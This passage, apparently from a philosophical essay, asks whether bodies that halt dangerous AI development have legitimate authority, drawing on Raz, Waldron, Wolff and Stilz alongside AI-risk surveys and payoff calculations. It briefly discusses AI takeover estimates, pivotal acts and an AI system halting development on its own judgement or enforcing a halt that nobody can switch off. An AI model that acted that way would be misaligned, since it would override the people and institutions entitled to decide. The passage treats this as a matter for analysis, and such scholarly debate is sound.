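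Besson adds an exception under which a rule does not morally bind a democratic state that refuses to consent to it, even though the rule may have authority over other states. The exception applies because states reasonably disagree about how to act together, and democratic institutions are people's best means of holding international power to account. Besson distinguishes this from an exemption. A state is exempt if the rule never had authority over it, perhaps because it would do no better by following the rule, whereas an exception suspends authority the rule would otherwise have. A democracy cannot use the exception to escape an absolute duty, such as the ban on torture.

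On this view, an international body that passed the other tests could bind China to a halt without its consent, but the United States could release itself by refusing. The halt would then fail to coordinate the two countries that matter most, and China would lose much of its reason to comply. One could extend Besson's limits by arguing that no democracy may expose foreigners to a serious risk of extinction, since they have no vote in it. That seems plausible, but it would narrow the exception considerably, and the United States could still dispute that its projects carried such a risk.

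### When authorities conflict

If authority is piecemeal, a developer may be subject to several authorities at once. States claim supreme authority over all matters, whereas an international body usually claims it only within its own area. These areas can overlap. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the World Trade Organization requires a state to enforce drug patents in a way that conflicts with human rights committees' recommendations on health care.

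Many apparent conflicts over a halt would be easy to resolve. If a treaty body orders a laboratory to stop and the laboratory's government only permits it to continue, the laboratory can stop without disobeying anyone. Suppose instead that the government orders the laboratory to finish a model for air defence. On Raz's theory, the laboratory has to ask which body's orders would help it act better on this matter. Neither body has authority over it just by claiming to be supreme. The government may know more about the military threat, while the treaty body may know more about whether rivals have stopped. If the government has joined the treaty, it has its own reason to withdraw the order.

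The treaty body and the government might both still pass the test. Nicole Roughan, a legal philosopher, argues that conflicting bodies have legitimate authority only if they consult each other in a way that improves their decisions. This gives the two bodies a good reason to talk, but a laboratory that must act immediately would still lack guidance if they refuse.

The two bodies would do better to agree on a procedure in advance. Suppose each has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real danger, with independent errors. If either could halt training, they would stop 19% of safe runs but miss only 1% of dangerous ones. If both had to agree, they would stop only 1% of safe runs but miss 19% of dangerous ones. A reasonable compromise would let either body order a short stop, which does little harm if mistaken, and require both to agree before extending it.

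## Weighing reasonable disagreement about AI risk

A developer ordered to halt may reply that many well-informed people think the danger is small. If they are right, obeying would not help the developer act on its reasons. And if nobody can tell who is right, it is unclear why the halting actor's estimate should prevail over the developer's.

### How far apart the estimates are

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk,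 2026).

Some of this spread probably has little to do with what researchers know about AI. Grace and colleagues asked another 661 people how likely the same outcome was to result from humans being unable to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall, yet the median answer was higher, at 10%.

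The sample may also be skewed. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, was among about 20,000 people invited but declined because many of the questions seemed to assume an existential threat. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but those rates don't show how many others declined for Dietterich's reason. The answers are also three years old. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, describes the results of a 2024 round as "coming soon".

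Other groups have given very different figures. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, tend to give the lowest. The most recent figures for AI experts in general come from a May and June 2026 survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
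| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| Leaders and thinkers in AI safety | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

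These questions differ in ways that matter for a halt. An AI that took control of every government without killing anyone would count as disempowerment but not as a catastrophe in the 2026 expert survey. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction. The same survey defined rapid progress as AI that could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Some of the disagreement about risk is therefore about how fast AI will progress, which will become clear over time.

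The 59 safety leaders gave answers from 5% to 95%. They attended a summit on existential risk, and people who think the risk is tiny seldom make a career of reducing it. Selection can have an even stronger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that people who came to an event at Harvard on the subject already gave a mean estimate of about 50%.

Individual researchers' figures need the same care. In a public discussion of the safety leaders' answers, one researcher put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at 35% and broadly accepted a colleague's estimate that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. Someone could report this view as a 35% risk if they meant takeover, or about a 9% risk if they meant extinction.

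### The case that AI is normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known recent case against treating superintelligence as an emergency. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue that an invention changes the world only as fast as people and organisations learn to use it, and that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. They expect this delay to give people time to find failures and keep control, using familiar methods such as audits and monitoring.

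They also think restrictions on who may build AI would do harm by concentrating power in a few hands and leaving society poorly prepared if the restrictions failed. They would rather make society resilient, for example by strengthening its defences against cyberattacks. If they are right, a halt would lead developers and the public to follow their own reasons less well.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong where AI's effects depend on adoption by cautious institutions. It is weaker inside AI laboratories, which can use a new system on the day they finish it and already rely on AI for a growing share of their research. A danger that arose there would not depend on adoption by slower institutions such as hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that being good at research does not itself give an AI power, since it would still need money, equipment and people's cooperation to take over.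 The two sides disagree in large part about how hard it would be for a very capable system to get these.

Other sceptics criticise the quality of the arguments for high risk. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Several papers tied the loss of control to machines becoming conscious or sentient, which nobody knows how to test for. Few considered the companies, infrastructure and politics on which any future AI would depend. This is a fair criticism of those papers, but the review left out blogs and books, where much of the debate takes place, and its search ended in September 2024. Poor arguments for a danger also do not show that it is small, but they do give the sceptic more reason to doubt precise estimates of it, including very low ones.

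### How high the risk must be for a halt to help

The earlier example of two developers shows how much depends on the estimate. Winning the race was worth 100, a catastrophe cost each developer 300, and a joint halt gave each of them 10. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% if one developer races and 2% if both do. If both race, each can expect

0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 300 = 43,

which is far better than the 10 from halting together. There is nothing for an authority to coordinate, and an order to stop would cost each developer 33.

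More generally, if q is the risk when both developers race, each one's expected payoff is 50 − 350q. A joint halt is better only when this falls below 10, which happens when q exceeds 40/350, or about 11.4%.

The median researcher's 5% is well below this threshold, and the mean of 16.2% is above it. At 5%, racing together is worth 32.5 to each developer. At 16.2%, it is worth −6.7. Someone who thought each researcher equally likely to be right should use the mean, because a small chance of a very high risk still adds to the expected loss. But a minority of very high answers pulls the mean up, so it is a poor guide if those researchers are less reliable than the rest. The same survey can therefore support opposite conclusions about a halt, even before anyone disputes its sample. (It also asked about all future AI, whereas q is the risk from one particular race.)

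The threshold depends on what people value. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000 instead of 300, perhaps because the developers give more weight to strangers, the threshold falls to about 3.8%, and even the median researcher's estimate would be high enough to make halting the better choice. The threshold rises if a halt leaves some danger in place. Suppose a 5% risk remained after both developers stopped, because of secret projects or systems that already exist. Halting together would then be worth −5.5, and the risk from racing would have to exceed about 16% before a halt was better. A halting actor that cites a survey to a developer must therefore also explain how far the halt would reduce the risk and why the catastrophe should be given the weight it is.

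Disagreement also makes a halt harder to enforce. With risks of 15% and 25%, a developer certain that its rival had stopped would gain 30 by racing. A developer that believes the risks are 1% and 2% expects to gain 86, and it would race even if it expected its rival to race too. Inspections showing that the rival had stopped would not change its decision, and the penalty needed to stop it would be nearly three times as large. The people who most doubt the danger would therefore be threatened with the harshest penalties, so it matters more whether the order binds them.

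### Whether it is enough to be right

Raz answers that an order can bind people who reasonably dispute it, since a developer's belief that its system is safe does not make it safe. In "Disagreement in Politics" (1998), which Kirby discusses at length, Raz denies that a constitution based on sound principles loses its legitimacy "because it is mistakenly disputed by some of its subjects". He adds that people with seriously mistaken views, such as Nazis, are part of why others want a government at all. Similarly, a developer that wrongly dismisses a grave danger may be the one an authority most needs to stop.

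In "Facing Diversity" (1990), Raz argues against philosophers who want governments to justify themselves without claiming that their principles are true. John Rawls, for example, hoped to base a theory of justice on ideas that people with very different beliefs could share. Raz thinks nobody can recommend a theory of justice without recommending it as true. On this view, an actor that halts AI development could not avoid the dispute about risk by saying that it relied only on common ground. If it ordered developers to stop, it would be claiming that the danger justified stopping, and it should defend that claim.

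The dispute is about a probability, but it can still have a true answer, because the question is whether the available evidence supports a risk high enough to justify the halt. If developers race at a 15% risk and nothing happens, that does not show the risk was zero. An order to halt may have been legitimate even if the catastrophe would never have come, just as a driver has good reason to wear a seat belt on a journey that turns out to be uneventful.

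On this position, if the evidence supports a risk of only 2%, the order has no authority over anyone under the coordination argument, however sincere and careful the actor was. An actor that was wrong about the danger would probably feel just as sure of its authority as one that was right. A halting actor's subjects must also be able to find out whether it is legitimate, and Kirby argues that deep disagreement can make this impossible.

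### Authority as a way of settling disputes

Critics of Raz think his account misunderstands the purpose of political authority. People need common decisions because they disagree, so a decision will not settle much if it binds people only when the decision-maker correctly judges that they have reason to comply. Each side will say that the balance of reasons favours its own position and carry on as before.

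The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron holds that a law deserves respect because of how a community made it. Hershovitz (2003) explains in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Waldron thinks people in politics feel a need for a common course of action even though they disagree about what it should be. When a fair vote produces a law, those who lost should not ignore or evade it, though they may campaign to repeal it. Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to equality. Everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour their own interests, so a person who overrides a democratic decision because of her own view treats other people's judgement as inferior to hers.

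On these views, a law that halted AI development might bind a developer even if the developer was right that the risk was small. But by the same reasoning, if a democratic legislature considers the evidence and votes to let development continue, a company that then orders its rivals to stop has no authority over them, even if it is right about the danger. A pivotal act has the weakest claim to authority, because the team that carries it out has not let anyone else decide the question.

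Raz replies that people also disagree about how to respond to disagreement. Some want a popular vote, some want experts to decide, and others think each developer should be free to decide for itself. If disagreement about AI risk calls for a fair procedure, disagreement about the procedure seems to call for another one, and so on without end. Waldron can stop the regress by insisting that voting is the fair way to decide, but then his account also depends on one side being right, about fairness rather than risk.

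People who can't agree about AI risk may still agree on how to make a decision about it, as the parties in most court cases do. Where they share a procedure, its authority will be easier to establish than the size of the danger. Americans have such a procedure in Congress and the courts, but no comparable procedure covers both Americans and Chinese, let alone everyone an AI catastrophe would kill.

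Hershovitz thinks that making decisions together through democratic procedures can be more important than getting them right. On this view, the normal justification thesis is incomplete because it considers only whether the directives are good. A defender of Raz might answer that people have reason to respect fair procedures, so obeying a democratic law already helps them act on their reasons. Hershovitz objects that the thesis would then be empty, since it could absorb any rival theory that turned out to be true. That objection seems too strong, because a reason to respect a fair vote can be one of the subject's reasons without being the only thing that counts. But it does show that a defender must say how much weight the vote has, and cannot add it whenever the thesis gives an unwelcome answer.

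Even Hershovitz allows that a fair procedure could lose its authority if it kept producing disasters. With AI, a single disaster might be enough. Respecting a law one thinks mistaken is easier to justify when there will be another chance to change it, which there would not be after extinction. This favours caution when a vote is close, but only up to a point, since the deaths of patients during a needless halt are also irreversible.

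### Disputes about whether to decide together

Defenders of authority reply that a common decision helps most when people disagree. If developers agreed about everything, each could work out the right course and expect the others to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes more generally that, without an authority, disagreement makes it hard for large groups to organise the coordinated response they need to problems such as violence and war.

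This is convincing when people agree that they need a common rule but disagree about which one, as Amodei and Lifland do over how to slow AI development. But a developer that puts the risk at 2% thinks there is no problem for a halt to solve. Waldron's "felt need" for a common decision is therefore missing, and an authority cannot create that need just by offering to make one.

Many researchers were in roughly this position in 2023. Grace and colleagues asked them what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so that they needn't worry about rivals getting ahead. Even so, 35% preferred slower progress, 39% preferred faster, and 27% chose the current speed. Only 5% wanted it much slower. Opinion may well have shifted since then, but the employees who signed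 *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 asked for the means to slow down, and people can want those means without thinking it is time to use them.

A halting actor might argue that a common decision is unavoidable. If one developer races, everybody bears the risk, so letting each developer choose also imposes an outcome on people who object to it. This is correct, and it shows that the public has a stake in the decision. It does not show that the decision should be a halt, or that this actor should make it. A sceptic can accept that society must decide how to treat AI and still think it should leave developers alone.

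Raz would answer that part of an authority's work is judging when coordination is needed, so a sceptical developer could have a duty to accept the actor's view that the race is dangerous enough to stop. But this answer depends on the actor's judgement of risk. The original coordination argument did not require the actor to know more than the developers, but once developers dispute the need to coordinate, the actor must know more than they do about whether it is needed, or at least be less biased.

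A more modest common decision might be acceptable to both sides. Suppose a developer puts the risk from joint racing at 2% but admits a 10% chance that it is wrong and the risk is really 25%. Its overall estimate is then 4.3%, so it still prefers racing, which is worth about 35. Now suppose a short joint pause would let researchers find out which figure is correct. The developers would race if the answer was 2% and halt if it was 25%, giving each an expected

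0.9 × 43 + 0.1 × 10 = 39.7,

before subtracting the cost of the pause. The developer should therefore accept any pause that costs it less than about 4.7. It has no reason to accept an indefinite halt, but it does have reason to follow an authority that can get its rivals to wait while everyone learns more. This depends on there being a test that could settle the matter in a short time. It also depends on the developer having some doubt, and one that is certain it is right would gain nothing from the pause by its own lights.

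### Choosing experts when the experts are split

If the halting actor needs better judgement about risk, it will probably have to rely on experts. Hershovitz notes that experts are harder to pick out in moral and political matters than in medicine. A patient can see whether a doctor's other patients recover, but nobody has a track record of predicting whether superintelligence will destroy humanity.

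Credentials do little to show whose estimate of AI risk to trust. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on the methods behind modern AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of the risk as 10–20%, 20% and less than 0.01% respectively. A layperson who trusted the most distinguished AI scientists would still have to choose among estimates the highest of which is more than a thousand times the lowest. Building AI systems also may not qualify anyone to predict their effects on society. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers may lack both general forecasting skill and expertise in the non-technical questions involved.

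Forecasting records are a more promising test, but so far they have not shown either camp to be more accurate. The tournament in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the groups did about equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who forecast well over five to eight years will hold different views on long-term risk. Some questions will not resolve until 2030, which may be too late for a decision about a halt. Even then, skill at predicting pandemics and elections might not extend to a kind of event that has never happened.

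Experts can still disagree widely about AI risk after long discussion. In one project, 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI read and argued about the question, the sceptics for a median of 80 hours and the concerned group for a median of 31. At the end, the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the concerned group put it at 20%. The organisers found some evidence that the gap wasn't due to poor effort or misunderstanding. So it isn't safe to assume that people on the other side have failed to study the question.

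When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Misunderstanding no doubt explains some of those concerns. But many researchers in the same survey, who presumably understand AI research, gave extinction a substantial chance.

An actor could try to avoid choosing sides by consulting a broader panel. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 people for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the others' answers. The study covered risks ranging from fraud and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue unintended goals, according to MIT's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Such a panel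 can help a government set priorities. But when the decision is whether to halt AI development, adding a specialist in fraud does little to settle a dispute about loss of control, and whoever picks the panel has considerable influence over its answer.

Asking AI systems would be worse. Kauk asked 241 language models the question about extinction and disempowerment, and their median estimate of the risk was 10%. Their answers varied far less than the researchers', but that may not reflect a consensus. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts and the like. The typical estimate also rose with the price of the model, from 7% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive. The threshold in the two-developer example, 11.4%, falls between these estimates, so an actor could get the answer it wanted by choosing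 which model to ask.

An actor that can't show which experts are right may still be able to base narrower orders on what they agree on. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance. People who disagree about extinction can still agree that developers have strong reasons to report accidents and to protect power grids and other critical systems from AI errors and attacks. An authority could order developers to do these things without deciding whether Bengio or LeCun was right, but it would have to decide that before ordering a long halt to all frontier training.

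## Asking which decisions people should make for themselves

An order to halt could reduce the danger and rest on reasons developers share, but still fail to bind them, because the decision was theirs to make. Robert Paul Wolff thought something like this was true of every order. Raz thinks it is true of only some, and uses the independence condition to identify them.

### Wolff's case against all authority

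Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, starts from the idea that people are responsible for what they do. Because they can reason about their choices, he argues, they have a continuing duty to work out what they ought to do, which includes finding out the facts, predicting outcomes and examining their own motives. They may learn about their duties from other people, but only as one mathematician learns from another, by following a proof and seeing that it is valid, rather than by taking someone's word, as people do when an explorer describes a distant country.

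Wolff holds that obeying someone means doing what they say because they say it, so a person who obeys always neglects the duty to judge for herself. He therefore denies that any state is legitimate.

Wolff's anarchist can comply with the law without recognising its authority. On a sinking ship where everyone is following the captain, a passenger may decide to do the same because confusion would lead to deaths. She would have the same reason to cooperate if the others were following a fellow passenger, so she is not recognising the captain's authority. A developer could treat an order to halt in the same way, stopping because it judges for itself that this is best once its rivals have stopped. But a developer that judged the danger to be small would then have no duty to stop, even though it is the most important one for the order to bind.

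Wolff also weakens his argument by accepting that it can be reasonable to put oneself in a doctor's hands. He wonders whether, in a world full of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable to keep one's autonomy. A defender of authority can then ask why following a good safety regulator should be any worse than following a good doctor. Critics have added that Wolff's argument would rule out promises, since a person who keeps a promise does not simply do what seems best at the time. A developer could not then promise to halt if its rivals did, although making that promise seems a responsible use of its judgement.

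### Choosing whom to follow

Raz agrees that people should use their own judgement, but thinks they can do so by choosing a reliable guide. A climber uses her judgement when she hires a mountain guide with a good record, and she keeps using it if she watches for signs that the guide is drunk or lost. Similarly, a developer might examine a treaty body's methods and past decisions and conclude that it would do better by following the body's orders. It would be odd to approve of this assessment but object to the developer acting on it.

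Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, points out that Raz answers Wolff without denying the moral importance Wolff gives autonomy. But Gur argues that even if this answer succeeds, some tension between authority and autonomy remains, because the answer is a "balancing act" in which one aspect of autonomy gives way to another. The developer in the example can still use its judgement about whom to follow, but it can no longer act on its judgement about whether a particular training run is safe. Gur seems to be right, since engineers who cancel a run they have carefully concluded is safe do lose something, even if they have good reason to cancel it.

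Obedience can also dull people's sense of responsibility. Gur quotes the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who thought this was the most far-reaching consequence of obedience to authority. This may be a greater danger for the people who enforce a halt than for the developers. A soldier with orders to destroy a data centre might stop asking whether anyone is still inside. Owens holds that responsibility passes to the superior when a subordinate obeys a binding command, but Wolff insists that people remain responsible for what they do even after they stop thinking about it. A halting actor should want its soldiers and inspectors to agree with Wolff.

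### What the independence condition protects

If obeying an authority always takes away some autonomy, the loss might be justified on some matters and not on others. A matchmaker with an excellent record might choose a better husband for a woman than she would, but the woman would have no duty to marry him, because choosing whom to marry is an important part of leading her own life. She loses nothing comparable when a regulator keeps a toxic pill off the market.

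The strength of a person's claim to decide for herself depends on the decision. An adult with cancer may refuse chemotherapy, even if her doctor is right that it would help her. But if a police officer at a road accident tells her to pull over for an ambulance, she should pull over. The treatment would affect her own body and how she spends the rest of her life, whereas pulling over only delays her by a minute and may save someone else's life.

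Raz does not think that every restriction reduces a person's autonomy. He wrote in 1986 that an autonomous person chooses his own trade, but that others may stop him from cutting down the trees in the next field without making him any less autonomous. The importance of a choice can also vary between people. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, imagines a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about the toys can leave the matter to the board, but the condition might fail for a member to whom making the decision was an important exercise of autonomy. Still, people don't escape an authority just by feeling strongly about its rules. The condition concerns how much it really matters that a developer controls its own training runs, however strongly the developer feels about controlling them.

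Raz gives no general list of decisions people should make for themselves. *Raz's "Service Conception" of Authority*, a book chapter on political obligation, concludes that his account raises but does not answer the question of where legitimate political authority ends. An actor that halts dangerous AI development would therefore have to make the comparison separately for each kind of decision it wants to take over.

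### Sorting the decisions a halt would take over

The easiest case is a decision to build a system that endangers strangers. Managers may value their freedom to run their company, but nobody has a strong interest in personally deciding how much danger to impose on others. If the danger is real, stopping the project matters more than letting the managers decide for themselves, so the decision is much more like whether to pull over for an ambulance than whom to marry.

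Research is harder to classify. In *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, Stilz (2024) includes choosing an occupation and reading, writing, speaking and thinking freely among the basic liberties. A limit on the computing power used for training resembles the rule against cutting down the trees, since researchers could still work on theory or smaller systems. But the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would also forbid people to teach or publish some kinds of research. A scientist forbidden to discuss the subject she has studied all her life has nearly lost her profession. She might still have a duty not to publish a method that would let anyone build a dangerous system cheaply, but the actor would need to justify this for particular kinds of results and could not rely on a general fear of the field.

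People use existing AI tools for many private decisions. A patient who asks a chatbot about the side effects of an operation is deciding about her own treatment, so an actor would have no authority to forbid her to use it on the grounds that she would choose better without it. This protection does not cover someone who uses the same system to break into a hospital's computers, or a laboratory that uses it to build a dangerous successor. But inspectors looking for the laboratory might have to read the patient's conversations too, so a halt on some uses of AI could intrude on private decisions that it did not forbid.

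Some people would accept the risk of superintelligence for themselves. They might compare it, as Bostrom does, to risky surgery, which each patient may normally choose or refuse. But superintelligence would affect everyone at once. A dying man who launched it would be deciding for his neighbours as well as himself, just as they would be deciding for him if they chose to wait. Since nobody can make this decision only for themselves, the question is which group should make it.

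### Decisions that belong to a people

Suppose the citizens of a democracy debate superintelligence for a year and then vote to build it, mainly to cure diseases. A treaty body that is better at judging the risk orders them to stop. They would comply better with the reasons that apply to them if they obeyed, so the order satisfies the normal justification thesis.

The control each person has alone is not enough to settle whether the independence condition is met. By that measure, the treaty body's override also appears to meet the condition, because each citizen had only one vote among tens of millions and so loses almost no control over the outcome. But by the same reasoning, a well-informed foreign power could take over all the country's decisions one at a time without any citizen ever losing much control.

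In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl propose an account of what is missing. They argue that citizens can be joint authors of their political affairs, against philosophers who say that a voter does not govern herself because she merely has a say in a collective choice. The co-author of a book may have written only one chapter, but she still has a complaint if the publisher secretly replaces the whole text.

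Stilz bases a people's right to govern itself on each member's interest in not being coerced by an institution alien to her judgements and values. Stilz voted for John Kerry in the 2004 US election, but she accepted George W. Bush as president because she was committed to the procedure that elected him. The case would have been different if a foreign army had installed him. Since a people's right to govern itself comes from the interests of individuals, one could include it in Raz's comparison by asking whether, on a given matter, acting rightly is more important than letting a people decide together.

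Stilz herself goes further. She denies that an international body can gain legitimacy just because states would do better by following it, an argument she associates with Raz and Waldron. A benevolent dictator or an occupying army might keep order and protect human rights without having a right to rule. In an interview, *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession* (Morales-Gálvez, 2021), she adds that if just government were enough, it would be hard to explain why a well-run state may not extend its rule to other countries. A halting actor that relied only on its superior judgement would face the same objections. (Stilz and Raz do not mean quite the same thing by legitimacy. For Stilz, a legitimate institution may make and enforce rules without interference, and she leaves open whether its subjects always have a duty to obey.)

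But self-determination does not protect the vote to build superintelligence if the project endangers other countries. Stilz thinks a people should be free to choose its constitution and economic system, but not to threaten other peoples' homes, basic rights or self-government. She therefore argues that an industrialised country's high carbon emissions are not its internal affair, since they may make small island states uninhabitable. An AI catastrophe could make every country uninhabitable. By contrast, a people has a strong claim to decide for itself whether AI should teach its children or help run its civil service, provided the effects are largely domestic.

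Companies can appeal to self-determination less plausibly than countries can. A developer that says society has a right to choose its technological future should be able to name a society that chose the developer's project. The political philosopher David Miller asks what kind of group can claim to govern itself. Whatever the full answer is, a company's shareholders and customers are not a plausible example. Countries that would bear the risk of a race without taking part in it also have a claim to govern themselves, and that claim may be a reason to stop the race.

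Peoples will disagree in good faith about what they owe one another, so someone has to decide which projects are too dangerous. Stilz argues that a powerful state wrongs the others if it imposes its own answer, because it makes itself legislator for the world and treats their judgement as too poor to count. She would object for the same reasons to a club of great powers that solved the climate problem without consulting anyone else. She proposes that major climate rules should bind every country, even those that withhold consent, once a qualified majority of the world's peoples supports them, which might mean a majority in both the global North and the global South.

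By this standard, a company or an AI system that halted development on its own judgement would have a very weak claim to authority. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have a better claim, but it lets only the United States and China amend its rules. A halt that most of the world's peoples had approved would have a much stronger claim, even over the democracy that voted to build superintelligence.

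Stilz thinks that other states may put pressure on a country that refuses to cooperate on wholly unreasonable grounds. Her example is President George H. W. Bush's statement in 1992 that the American way of life was "not up for negotiation", which offered no justification to the people harmed by American emissions. A poor country that burns coal because it has no other energy source is not being unreasonable, unless others offer to help it develop renewable energy. Similarly, a country with few doctors might reasonably reject a halt that took away its diagnostic AI unless others helped replace it.

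The comparison with climate change is weaker where people dispute the size of the danger. A government that thinks the risk from superintelligence is 1% can cite respected experts, so it may be mistaken without being unreasonable. The case for coercing it is then less clear than for a government that refuses to justify itself. Stilz also limits coercion to outside pressure such as tariffs, because direct interference within a country would subject its citizens to alien rule. She reports that even optimistic studies find that sanctions secure compliance in only about a third of cases. She expects them to work partly by changing a country's politics over time, so a government close to completing a dangerous system might finish it before they take effect.

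### Whether a halt protects later choices

A halting actor can reply that a halt postpones one decision, whereas extinction would prevent all later ones. In the interview with Morales-Gálvez, Stilz accepts that a group's claim to self-determination may give way when granting it would have terrible consequences, such as a civil war. The group keeps its claim but may have to wait until conditions are safer. On this view, the treaty body could stop the democracy's project now as long as its citizens could take up the question again later.

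This is a good argument, but it can easily justify too much. If a people expects to make 100 more decisions as important as this one, and a catastrophe would prevent all of them, a halt saves more decisions on average than it takes away whenever it removes a risk of more than 1%. With 10,000 such decisions ahead, a risk of just over one in 10,000 is enough. By the same reasoning, an authority could forbid much of biology, or cancel any election that a future tyrant had a small chance of winning. It could also forbid a twenty-year-old to climb mountains, since a fall might deprive her of sixty years of choices. The mistake is to treat autonomy as making as many choices as possible. Someone who is never allowed to take a serious risk has little control over her life, even if she lives long and makes many choices.

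The argument is more convincing when a halt protects people other than those who want to take the risk. The climber mainly endangers herself, but an AI developer may endanger people who have no part in its decision. It also matters whether a milder measure would work. Constitutional limits on a president's power can guard against tyranny while restricting self-government much less than cancelling elections would. Amodei thinks that slowing AI development would similarly make a halt unnecessary, so an actor using this argument to justify a halt has to explain why slowing down would be too dangerous.

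People must also actually be able to make the later choice. If a halt ends after one year unless a representative body renews it, the decision stays with the people who have to live with it. An AI that enforces a halt and that nobody can switch off might prevent them from ever deciding again. Long halts fall between these cases, because people who die during a thirty-year halt will never take part in the decision it was meant to preserve. An actor that appeals to people's future choices should therefore find a short halt much easier to defend than one that lasts a generation.

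### When the two values cannot be compared

To apply the independence condition, one must be able to tell whether acting rightly matters more than deciding for oneself. Sometimes there may be no answer, which is different from the two being equally important. Suppose a citizen cannot say whether reducing a danger by ten percentage points matters more than letting her country make its own decision. If the two were exactly equal, acting rightly would matter more once the reduction was eleven points. If she has weighed everything carefully and still cannot say which matters more at eleven points, the two values may be incomparable over this range.

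Raz replies that the two values are often connected. For example, a laboratory that makes its own safety decisions may get better at recognising danger, so deciding for itself now would help it to act rightly later. Placani accepts that such connections may exist but thinks they hardly solve the problem. Raz concedes that when the values are incommensurate, "whether one is then subject to authority is undetermined". In such cases, even someone who knew all the facts could not use the theory to determine whether they were bound, so the theory itself is limited.

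The limit should not affect the most extreme cases. Even if two values have no common scale, a very large loss of one can clearly matter more than a trivial loss of the other. A laboratory's interest in setting its own training schedule matters far less than a 25% chance that everyone will die. At the other extreme, nobody should have to accept an arranged marriage because it would slightly reduce her risk of divorce.

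Incomparability is more likely when a people takes a serious risk mainly with its own future. A country might vote to let AI systems run most of its economy, knowing that it could gradually lose the ability to govern itself. Even if a treaty body is right that this is unwise, it is hard to say whether avoiding the mistake matters more than letting the citizens make this choice together, so the service conception may not settle whether an order to stop would have authority.

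A presumption in favour of liberty or of safety could break the deadlock, but either would have to come from outside Raz's test. A presumption against the treaty body seems reasonable here, since it claims to impose a duty and the risk falls mainly on the people who chose to take it. The body could still advise the country against the plan. It could also issue a narrower order, such as requiring the country to keep its AI systems from operating abroad. That order would protect other peoples and leave the citizens free to decide how to run their own economy.

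## Answering the objection that nobody consented

An order to halt might help developers act on the reasons that already apply to them, and leave them the decisions they ought to make for themselves, even though none of them agreed to take orders from the halting actor. Many people would reject the actor's claim to authority just because nobody consented to it. They may mean that only consent can bind anyone, that this actor has no standing to give orders, that its motives are wrong, or that it reached its decision unfairly. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

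### Consent as the only source of authority

The political philosopher A. John Simmons, who follows John Locke, takes the strictest view, that everyone has a right not to have others impose duties on them and can give up this right only by consenting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such consent to a promise, but it goes further than most promises. Someone who promises to pay £50 takes on one duty, while someone who consents to a ruler also gives the ruler the power to create more duties for her. But Locke thought that consent could not give a ruler the right to "destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" the people.

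If legitimacy requires consent, few governments, if any, are legitimate, because few people have ever consented to their government. An actor that halts dangerous AI development would usually lack consent too. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would bind the governments that signed it, but a developer in California does not consent just because the US government signs. The six companies that signed the accord with President Trump consented to its terms, which do not include a halt.

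Locke argued that people who stay in a country tacitly consent to its laws. David Hume replied that most people cannot afford to leave. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship against his will, who does not accept the captain's authority merely by staying aboard instead of jumping into the sea.

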